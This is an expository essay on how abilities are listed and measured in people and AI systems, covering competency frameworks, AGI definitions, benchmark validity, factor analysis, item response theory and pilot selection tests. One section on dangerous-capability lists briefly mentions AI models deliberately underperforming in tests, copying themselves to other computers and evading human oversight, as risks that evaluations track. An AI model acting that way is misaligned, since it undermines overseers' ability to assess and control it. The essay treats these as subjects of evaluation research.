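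The results were better with people who knew the jobs. At a specialty materials company, each panel had a job holder, a supervisor, a personnel specialist and a colleague from another department who depended on the job. Panels that saw only the strategy reached a reliability of .68, and panels that also saw the job's tasks reached .74. The share of variation that reflected differences between jobs was 13% without task information and 26% with it. The two sets of panels rated different jobs, though, and only two per set, so the jobs themselves may explain part of the improvement. Even with task information, about 64% of the variation came from random error and from raters disagreeing about which job needed a competency more. A panel can also agree and still be wrong, since its four members may share a mistaken idea of what the job involves.

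### "Strategic thinking" as an example

Suppose a company's framework includes this invented entry: "*Strategic thinking*: is curious about the industry, analyses trends, prepares long-term plans and delivers lasting growth."

Curiosity is a trait, preparing plans is a task, and growth is a result. A manager may do well on one without the others. She may write excellent plans for a product that a new law then makes worthless, while a less able manager may see years of growth in a booming market. A single rating for strategic thinking doesn't show which of these the supervisor had in mind.

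Including the result in the definition also makes it impossible to test whether strategic thinkers bring growth, as the company presumably believes. The company could otherwise check this by following managers for a few years, but if a manager counts as a strategic thinker only when growth follows, the belief is true by definition.

The same framework probably has entries for analytical skill, business sense and good judgement. A manager who is good with figures may earn credit under all of them, so an average across the framework counts that skill several times, much as Münsterberg's ranking counted attention twice. The company probably has no separate test for any of these entries. A supervisor marks them all once a year, perhaps in one sitting and from one general impression. Somebody would have to examine how the marks correlate to find out whether they reflect several attributes or one.

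A job analyst would distinguish the task, the ability it requires, the test of that ability, and the criterion for success in the job. If the task is to draft a five-year plan for a product line, one ability it requires may be working out how several changes will affect one another. An examiner could test that ability with an unfamiliar business case. The product line's growth would then be a criterion for checking later whether people who did well on the test also did well in the job.

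### Lists of general AI abilities

The OECD's AI capability indicators have nine scales, each with five levels, the highest of which represents human-equivalent performance. Experts described the levels and decided which one current systems had reached, using both benchmarks and their own judgement. One scale covers "knowledge, learning and memory". A language model may know far more than any person but retain nothing from one conversation to the next, and a single level can't represent both. Another scale, "robotic intelligence", overlaps with the scales for vision and manipulation, because a robot that works in a kitchen needs both. But each level has a written description, so readers can see what a rating means and dispute it.

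*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. The model divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score". GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

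Critics of this list raise different objections. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves of using ten areas that psychologists had fixed in advance, because a system then can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. But somebody still had to choose how to adapt the tests for AI and how much weight to give each ability, and those choices don't come from the human model. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues admit this, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but can't form long-term memories, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

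The total also depends on how finely the list divides abilities, even if the model's abilities stay the same. On a scale of 0 to 100 for each ability, GPT-5's scores add up to 570, an average of 57. The list has separate entries for storing and retrieving long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored 0 and 40. Merging them into one entry with a score of 20 would raise the average to 550/9, or about 61. Mathematics is one entry that covers five subjects, from arithmetic to calculus. If each subject had its own entry with a score of 100, the average would be 970/14, or about 69.

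Google DeepMind has a different list of ten. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) hypothesize eight basic faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. They want to test each faculty with several unpublished tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of those people a system outperforms. Suitable tests don't yet exist for much of the list, especially learning, attention, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

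The three lists divide up the same ground quite differently:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three entries | One entry | Part of one entry |
| Mathematics | One entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Social skills | Spread over other entries | One entry | One entry |
| Speed | One entry | Outside the list, but worth measuring | No separate entry |
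| Creativity | No separate entry | Outside the list, as hard to isolate | One entry |
| Handling objects | Excluded | Part of "generation" | One entry |

Researchers also disagree about what it means to have an ability. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it large amounts of earlier text or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, partly because they expect the workarounds to fail on work that builds up over weeks. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, not how, and would test it together with its built-in tools. They could therefore credit a model that keeps good notes with plenty of long-term memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would say it has none. Testing the model on a month-long project would be better evidence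 of whether it can run one than either definition.

The human origin of these lists is a deeper problem. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model groups tests together because people who do well on one tend to do well on another. As with digit span, the same may not be true of models. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that evaluators can use a human taxonomy to organise their tests, but that this doesn't show that AI abilities have the same structure.

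### Using O*NET to assess AI at work

Researchers who study AI and employment often start from O*NET's lists of tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. In the first, experts, or language models used in their place, judge whether AI could complete each task. In the second, researchers match records of real conversations with AI to the listed tasks. Neither method tests a system on the work itself. The judgments go out of date quickly, and the conversation records cover only what people already use AI for.

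Another limitation of O*NET's lists of human attributes is that they emphasise what distinguishes one adult from another, because employers can take the rest for granted. Employers don't advertise for someone who will notice that a delivery hasn't arrived, but this is where models went wrong in Vending-Bench. Such lists can therefore leave out the abilities most worth checking in a machine. McClelland's comparison of outstanding and average workers has the same limitation.

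Prunty and colleagues therefore wrote a list of 18 basic abilities, including memory, planning and understanding other people. They had a language model rate how much of each ability every benchmark question demanded, then used the questions to estimate the level of each ability in six AI systems. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their own work. This is a sensible question to ask employees, who know more about their own jobs than about the future of AI. The researchers combined the two sets of results to estimate which work would suit which system.

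The employees gave similar answers across different kinds of work, which Prunty and colleagues interpret as a shared cognitive core. This may be right, because most office jobs involve remembering things and dealing with people. But Lievens and colleagues treated a failure to distinguish between jobs as a sign of poor ratings, and the employees' answers may be similar because people rate abstract abilities poorly. Starting from detailed tasks would help separate the two explanations. The method also measures how important an ability is, not how much of it a task requires. A system may score well on the most important abilities and still fall short of what the job needs, so Prunty and colleagues recommend using the results to choose what to try out, not to replace trials.

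A job and a benchmark may both involve "reasoning" but require different abilities. Reynolds warns that using the same broad noun for two things is the easiest way to hide a gap in an argument. Answering legal questions about a supplied text and finding the current law for a client are both "legal reasoning", but success at the first doesn't establish success at the second.

### What benchmarks measure

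Even a careful list of abilities needs a good test for each entry. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, mostly from 2020 onwards. The benchmarks came from a pool of some 46,000 papers from six leading conferences. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

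About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". In 61% of cases, the benchmark measured several abilities combined. One benchmark of "agentic capabilities", for example, depended on recognising what the user wants, behaving as intended, and producing output in the right format. A model that fails may be bad at any of these, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring them separately. Only 53% of papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

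Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as an example. Its makers wanted to study reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors wouldn't count against it, but the calculator wasn't part of the benchmark, so other researchers might test a model without one and get a lower score. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of school mathematics, and that its makers should have explained how far it also measures logical reasoning.

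The exact percentages are uncertain because the reviewers had to make judgements and didn't always agree. When a second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, average agreement was .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, so it provides little evidence about the agent tasks that now matter most for safety. But a modest error in the percentages would not change the finding that many benchmark makers give little or no reason to think their tests measure the ability in the title.

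### Lists of dangerous capabilities

AI companies and regulators keep lists of abilities that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main list had three items: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk had to meet several conditions to get on the list, including being measurable. Risks that didn't meet them all, such as a model that copies itself to other computers or deliberately underperforms in tests, went on a secondary list for research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list that April, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list in September.

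Requiring measurability keeps out entries that nobody can test, but it can also keep a serious danger off the main list because evaluators haven't yet found a way to measure it. The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI law, is much broader. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 capabilities and 9 propensities in the code. A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as making up facts. A similar distinction would have been useful for "strategic thinking".

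But some of the code's entries have the same faults as that example. "Long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" combines three abilities, and a model might forecast well but plan badly. "Autonomy" overlaps with several other entries, because a model that replicates itself or evades human oversight is also acting on its own. Automated AI research is a whole occupation, which requires planning, using tools and much else. These overlaps matter when someone counts entries or adds up scores, but they do little harm if the list is only a reminder of what to look for.

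Prandi and colleagues matched the code's 22 entries to 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, using a language model to label the questions. These are some of the results:

| Entry in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
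| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The zeros are for abilities that could lead to humans losing control of AI, one of four major risks the code requires developers to assess. So the six benchmarks, which include well-known tests of general knowledge and common sense, provide no evidence about those abilities. A developer who submitted only these scores would not have assessed that risk.

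The six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied all consist of questions and answers. They left out coding tests, which are more relevant to automated AI research, so their results don't show that nobody tests for the missing abilities. Public tests of these abilities already existed by then. The evaluation group METR had published RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, which covers self-replication. Yet Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites the study as finding no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers better evidence for a shortage, describing the evidence on the relevant capabilities and propensities as scattered and unevenly evaluated.

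The large numbers in the table should be read as carefully as the zeros. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a model that picks the wrong capital city from four options may just not know the answer. MMLU's actual test has only about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 in the study must come from the practice material distributed with it. The language model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. But the whole collection has only 31 cyber questions, and a sample of that size would probably contain none of them, so the check is little evidence that the labels are accurate for the rarest entries.

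### What a list can establish without measurement

A list of abilities lets people notice what tests leave out. Prandi and colleagues could identify abilities that the six benchmarks did not cover only because the EU code had listed them. Publishing a list of dangerous capabilities in advance also makes it harder for a developer to leave one out of a safety report after seeing the results. For both purposes, the entries need only be clear enough for people to agree on what counts as a test of each one.

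A list of abilities can't establish whether a model has any of them, or to what degree, however eminent its authors. Agreement between lists adds little. Prunty and colleagues note that their list is similar to other recent ones, but all these lists are based on research into human psychology, so some similarity is likely whatever AI systems are like.

Expert reasoning about how a system works can't replace a test either. Companies selling AI legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up answers in real legal documents. Reynolds reports that researchers who tested such tools found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

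## What correlations between test scores show

Experts who list abilities in advance may divide them in the wrong places. In factor analysis, researchers instead start from the scores and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. The English psychologist Charles Spearman laid the foundations of this method in 1904, after he found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a *general factor*, which he called *g*. Researchers now analyse AI models' benchmark scores in the same way, and several have also reported a general factor.

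### One ability or thousands of small processes

Suppose a large group of people take three tests. Scores on tests 1 and 2 correlate .72, scores on tests 1 and 3 correlate .63, and scores on tests 2 and 3 correlate .56. In Spearman's model, each score has two parts:

score = loading × g + specific part

Here g is the person's general ability, and the specific part covers everything that affects only this test, including luck. The *loading* is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of .9, .8 and .7 reproduce all three correlations exactly:

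- .9 × .8 = .72
- .9 × .7 = .63
- .8 × .7 = .56

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, in this case 81%, 64% and 49%.

This perfect fit isn't evidence for g, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Spearman needed at least four tests, because four loadings may fail to fit the six correlations between them. Under the model, a fourth test with a loading of .6 must correlate .54, .48 and .42 with the others. Spearman checked the fit by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. All three ways of pairing the tests should give the same product, and here .72 × .42, .63 × .48 and .54 × .56 all equal .3024. Real scores often came close to this pattern, which he took as support for g.

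In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores could fit the pattern without any general ability. He demonstrated it with imaginary tests whose scores he made up by throwing dice. Imagine that the mind has 10,000 small, independent processes and that each test draws on some of them at random. Test 1 uses 8,100 of them, test 2 uses 6,400 and test 3 uses 4,900. A person's score is the sum of how well each of those processes works. Tests 1 and 2 will share about 81% of 6,400 processes, or 5,184. Their correlation is the number they share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

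5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 / 7,200 = .72

The same calculation gives .63 and .56 for the other pairs. A fourth test that used 3,600 processes would correlate .54, .48 and .42 with the others, so it would pass Spearman's check as well.

Spearman would take a loading of .9 to mean that a test is a fairly pure measure of one ability, while Thomson would take it to mean that the test uses a large part of the mind. Both accounts allow the same forecasts. A person's total over all of Thomson's 10,000 processes correlates .9 with test 1, so a tester could estimate that total, call it g and use it to predict scores on a new test. The accounts differ on the effects of training. Training that raised Spearman's g would raise scores on every test, but training a hundred of Thomson's processes would not help on a test that used none of them. Correlations among untrained people cannot show which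 would happen. Spearman's g was therefore a good summary of his data, but the data did not support his further idea that g was a kind of mental energy.

### Different factors from the same scores

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced g with several separate abilities. In 1938 he published an analysis of 56 tests and reported factors for verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory, among others. But once an analysis has more than one factor, the same correlations fit many different sets of loadings. This invented example describes four tests in two ways:

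| Test | General factor | Words versus numbers | Verbal factor | Number factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Reading | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Arithmetic | .70 | −.30 | .28 | .71 |
| Algebra | .70 | −.30 | .28 | .71 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation between the tests. With the general factor and the contrast between words and numbers, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate .70 × .70 − .30 × .30 = .40. With the verbal and number factors, they correlate .71 × .28 + .28 × .71, which is also .40. Both descriptions give .58 for the two verbal tests and for the two mathematical ones.

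Psychologists call changing from one description to another *rotation*, and the scores cannot be used to determine which description is right. Thurstone preferred rotations in which each test had high loadings on a few factors and loadings near zero on the rest, because these were easier to interpret. But requiring the factors to be uncorrelated may hide a general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks, warns that such a rotation spreads the general variation over factors that are only artificially independent. Thurstone later allowed his factors to correlate, and a second factor analysis, applied to those correlations, can then find a general factor.

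So Spearman and Thurstone could both describe the same scores correctly. A psychologist needs other evidence, such as from training or brain injuries, to say that g or verbal ability is a thing in people's heads. The factors also depend on who takes the tests and which tests they take. Like McClelland's comparison of outstanding and average workers, factor analysis misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree.

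### Traits, methods and assessment centres

Two tests can also correlate because they share a method. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on two questionnaires that count agreement, whatever their topics. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. A tester measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations.

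Suppose a company rates applicants on planning and persuasion, first in a written exercise and then in a group discussion. These invented correlations show two patterns it might find:

| Pair of ratings | If ratings reflect the traits | If ratings reflect the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in writing and planning in discussion | .60 | .15 |
| Planning in writing and persuasion in writing | .25 | .60 |
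| Planning in writing and persuasion in discussion | .15 | .10 |

Ratings of the same trait by different methods should agree, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. For *discriminant validity*, they should also agree more closely than ratings of different traits do, even when the different traits share a method.

Many employers collect this kind of data in assessment centres, where observers rate the same list of qualities in each exercise. In a 1982 paper, Paul Sackett and George Dreher analysed the ratings from three organisations. In all three, ratings of different qualities in the same exercise correlated more strongly than ratings of the same quality in different exercises. In two of them, a candidate's rating for a quality in one exercise was almost uncorrelated with the rating for the same quality in another. An employer who averages a candidate's planning ratings across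 such exercises therefore has little evidence for telling her that she is a weak planner.

Some psychologists blamed the observers, who may have rated every quality from one general impression of how the exercise went. Others thought that candidates really behave differently in different situations, so that someone can be persuasive in writing but quiet in a group. Filip Lievens tested both ideas in 2002 by showing observers videotaped candidates whose performance he knew. Observers gave consistent candidates similar ratings across exercises, and when a candidate was much better at one quality than another, they rated the two qualities differently. Observers can therefore tell the qualities apart when the differences are clear, and part of the pattern that Sackett and Dreher found probably comes from how candidates behave.

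The psychologist Charles Lance argued in 2008 that employers should accept this and score how well people do each exercise. In 2016 Duncan Jackson and colleagues separated more sources of variation than earlier researchers had. They attributed most of the reliable variation to general performance and the exercises, and almost none to the qualities themselves. An exercise that resembles the job can still help predict who will do it well, even if "planning" isn't a trait that candidates have.

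AI evaluators have a similar problem when they test each ability with one benchmark in one format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should correlate with each other. But if MATH scores correlate just as highly with scores on history trivia, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

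Tests that measure the same ability in people may also not correlate when models take them. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on psychological tasks, reports a correlation between working-memory tasks of .32 in people but .08 in models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. Scores on another pair of tasks correlated .44 in models and .06 in people. In both cases, it would be wrong to name the models' abilities after the human ones.

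### The search for a general factor in language models

In factor studies of AI, models take the place of people and benchmarks take the place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that this analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme assumptions that researchers compare. One, implicit in many leaderboards, is that each benchmark measures a separate ability, so that skill at mathematics is unrelated to skill at following instructions. The other is that a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

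The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard of 3,862, after removing those they considered redundant. They could not fit the human abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Kearns, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

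Later studies of ordinary benchmarks have mostly favoured one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* compared its factors with those found in random numbers, which also contain some chance correlations. Its largest factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 benchmarks, far above the random limit of 1.8. The next accounted for 0.9, below its limit of 1.6, so the paper kept only one. It also reports that tests of structure and tests of prediction disagreed about the economic benchmarks it examined, so finding one factor doesn't settle what the scores can predict.

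The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), where one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The paper treats this as consistent with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, but it used a different method, *principal component analysis*, which summarises all the variation in the scores, including what is specific to each test. In the three-test example, g accounts for 65% of the total variation, while the first principal component accounts for 76%. Although most of the benchmarks in the study were closely related, scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, correlated only .04.

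A strong general factor may also partly reflect how similar the popular benchmarks are to each other. *CogBattery* used tasks from psychology instead, and its first component explained only 39% of the variation in scores.

### Is the general factor only size?

Larger models, trained on more data, do better at almost everything, and this alone could make benchmark scores correlate. If two benchmarks each correlate .7 with model size and otherwise have nothing in common, they will correlate .7 × .7 = .49 with each other. Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflects model size.

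To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects that people swap. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, and model size could account for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then tried a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and the abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. This analysis gave two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third with 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion.

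The results support this only in part. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, the three largest factors hardly changed, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than size, had broken up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from .64 to .48, so the tasks still had a lot in common. Knowing one cause of an ability also doesn't make the ability illusory, just as height isn't another name for age even though children grow taller as they get older. Larger models might have more of one general ability, or more of many small ones, as in Thomson's account.

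Kearns also left out each task in turn and predicted how the best fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new model, 1.47 with a method based on principal components and 3.56 with size alone. A few estimated abilities therefore predicted performance much better than size did. But the gap between 1.16 and 1.47 could easily be due to chance, and about 70% of it came from a single task, so the evidence doesn't show that the new model estimates abilities more accurately than the principal components method.

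### Indices that compare models across benchmarks

Developers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and benchmarks go out of use once most models get nearly full marks. This makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Item response theory helps because it estimates a model's ability and the questions' difficulty together. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

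P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

In this invented example, a is 1 and each benchmark has a single difficulty. Model A has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 90%. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 40%. Model C has taken both and scored 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, C's 95% gives it an ability of 2.94. Since C got half the hard questions right, their difficulty must also be 2.94. A's ability is then 2.20 and B's is 2.54, so B is the stronger model although its score was 50 points lower.

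The comparison depends on C and on the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same ability. If the hard benchmark is about law and C has had extra training in law, the questions will look easier than they are and the estimate of B's ability will be too low. In practice, many models and benchmarks provide the links, so one unusual model distorts the estimates less.

Difficulty also determines how much evaluators learn from each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* explains that, in the simplest version of the theory, the information from an answer is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. The information is .25 when that chance is 50% and about .01 when it is 99%, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as 25 easy ones. Evaluators can use far fewer questions if they choose each one based on the answers so far.

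*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used this approach to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated ability of AI systems on this scale rose steadily over time, even though the statistical model did not include their release dates.

The zero point and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores stay the same, so it makes no sense to say that a model with an index of 140 is twice as capable as one with 70. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a scale of this kind ranked models almost exactly as the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis did, with rank correlations of .91 to .99. The extra statistics may therefore make little difference when models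 have been tested on the same benchmarks. Their main benefits are that they allow comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks and give each estimate a margin of error.

Those margins can vary a lot. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts imprecise estimates towards the average for models that first went on sale in the same month. This is sensible for a study of prices, where the averages matter most. But the score of a model with few test results then depends partly on the scores of other models, so it would be poor evidence of whether that particular model can do something dangerous.

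A single index also assumes that one ability is enough to explain the scores, and theories that estimate separate skills make their own assumptions. Jo and Wilson applied two such theories to the same answers from seven small models. When they added "world knowledge" to the list of skills they assumed the questions required, the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers had not changed.

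### Models are not independent individuals

The usual statistics for factor analysis treat test-takers as independent members of a stable population. But AI models share training data and methods, and many on public leaderboards are adjusted copies of one another, so the 4,395 models in Kearns's sample come from far fewer separate attempts to build a model. Kearns adds that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly as new models replace old ones.

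One reply is to treat related models as a family and check whether the results depend on which families are in the sample. *CogBattery* did this with 54 models from 23 families. It found two factors whether it used individual models or family averages. The first component correlated about .80 with model size. But the smaller factor was unstable. Across new samples of families, its similarity to the original ranged from .42 to almost 1, where 1 means identical. So the overlap between models is a bigger problem for fine distinctions between abilities than for the broad finding that some models do better at most things.

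People are not fully independent either, as pupils, for example, share teachers and textbooks. The objection also matters less if the aim is only to describe the models in the sample. A company choosing among twenty existing models doesn't need them to represent a wider population, but someone predicting the abilities of next year's models does.

The ADeLe Team, which developed a different method, considers the changing population of models the main problem. If nearly every model in a generation has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability won't appear as a factor. The team blames changing populations and narrow sets of benchmarks for the conflicting results so far, which include one, two and three factors. It also criticises the Epoch index because adding models or benchmarks can shift the scale.

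Comparing trained and untrained copies of one model avoids part of this problem. If training on one narrow skill consistently improved several supposedly separate abilities, those abilities would be more likely to have a common cause.

### Measuring what each question demands

A different response is to estimate a model's abilities without using any other model's results. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued that tests of underlying abilities would make it possible to predict how a system would do on tasks it hadn't been tested on. If an AI system did very well at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, they wrote, we could confidently predict how it would do as a medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks. Several of the same researchers later helped test a version of this idea on benchmark questions,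 in work that *Nature* published in 2026.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) started with the questions and wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a description and examples for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated .86 on average with those that five people had agreed on.

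A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. The calculation uses only questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as their demand on any other. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Repeating the hardest of those questions hundreds of times would lower the model's average score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding or removing other models wouldn't change its ability either.

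Zhou and colleagues then trained a small program for each of 15 models to predict which questions the model would get right. The program used the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They judged the predictions by the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives .50, and so does a model's average score, because it is the same for every question. These are the averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones:

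| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 features | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| The six most useful features | .81 | .78 | .74 |
| Unfamiliarity, length and guessability only | .74 | .70 | .64 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | .84 | .79 | .69 |

The ratings were no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks but held up better on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities typically differed from the actual success rates by only 1 to 4 percentage points, which makes them useful for deciding which questions to trust a model with.

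These results are weaker evidence that the 18 abilities explain the models' performance. Three of the features are not abilities. They describe how unfamiliar a question is, how long it would take a person and how hard it is to guess. On their own, these three gave .74 on familiar tasks. The other features helped, but a good part of the success came from the way people write benchmark questions. The program also learned directly from the ratings and the model's past results, without using the model's ability scores. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that compares a model's abilities with a question's demands, and it reached .76. The formula needed no training, so comparing it with .84 isn't quite fair, but it tests more directly whether abilities explain success.

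The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, says that the initial choice of ability scales matters little if researchers then build predictive models and select the dimensions that work best. If other lists would predict about as well, good predictions don't show that the team's list divides abilities correctly.

The decline on new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from .85 on familiar tasks to .71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models of the time. Today's models are far stronger than o1, and many work as agents, but the 16,108 questions were all text and involved hardly any interaction. Researchers would have to extend the scales to harder and longer work and check whether the predictions still hold before using the method on an agent that spends a day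 repairing software.

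## Whether test scores predict performance at work and in use

Zhou and colleagues trained a program that predicts which test questions a model will get right, so the predictor and the outcome both come from tests. An employer or a safety team cares about what happens outside the test. To study this in people, researchers record their test scores and later compare them with how those people did. Most of these follow-up studies have no performance data for the people with the lowest scores, because they never got the job.

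### Pilots admitted regardless of their scores

Between 1926 and 1935 the American army accepted men for flight training if they had two years of college and passed a strict medical examination. About 61% of them failed the course. During the Second World War the Army Air Forces added a day and a half of psychological tests, including tests of mechanical knowledge, map reading and coordination of hands and feet. It used the results to give each man a pilot score from 1 to 9.

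In 1943 the psychologists who ran these tests checked them by having the Air Forces send more than a thousand applicants to flight training whatever their scores. Recruiting boards around the country signed up the applicants, all of whom met the medical requirements. The usual screening exam would have rejected 42% of them before they took the main tests. Their service records left out the pilot scores, so the flight schools could not favour the high scorers.

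Of the 1,143 men who started, 265 qualified as pilots. *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* reports that everyone who scored 1 failed, compared with 23.9% of those who scored 9. This is much better evidence than the Army had for its Alpha test in 1918, when commanders saw the grades before choosing men for officer training. The scores were still far from perfect. About a quarter of the men who scored 4 or 5 qualified, so a school that accepted only high scorers would have turned away some good pilots. But training a pilot cost $25,000, and for the Air Forces, avoiding paying for hundreds of failures was worth losing some good pilots.

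### Combat and civilian careers

Captain John Jenkins, a Navy psychologist, wanted to know whether the tests also identified men who were good in combat. His team asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. The pilots named 4,325 men. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army Air Forces reached the same conclusion with their own measures.

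Combat may require different qualities from training, such as steadiness under fire. The nominations may also have measured popularity. Or the men in combat may have differed too little for the tests to predict who would do well, since they had already got through selection and training. The results fit all three explanations.

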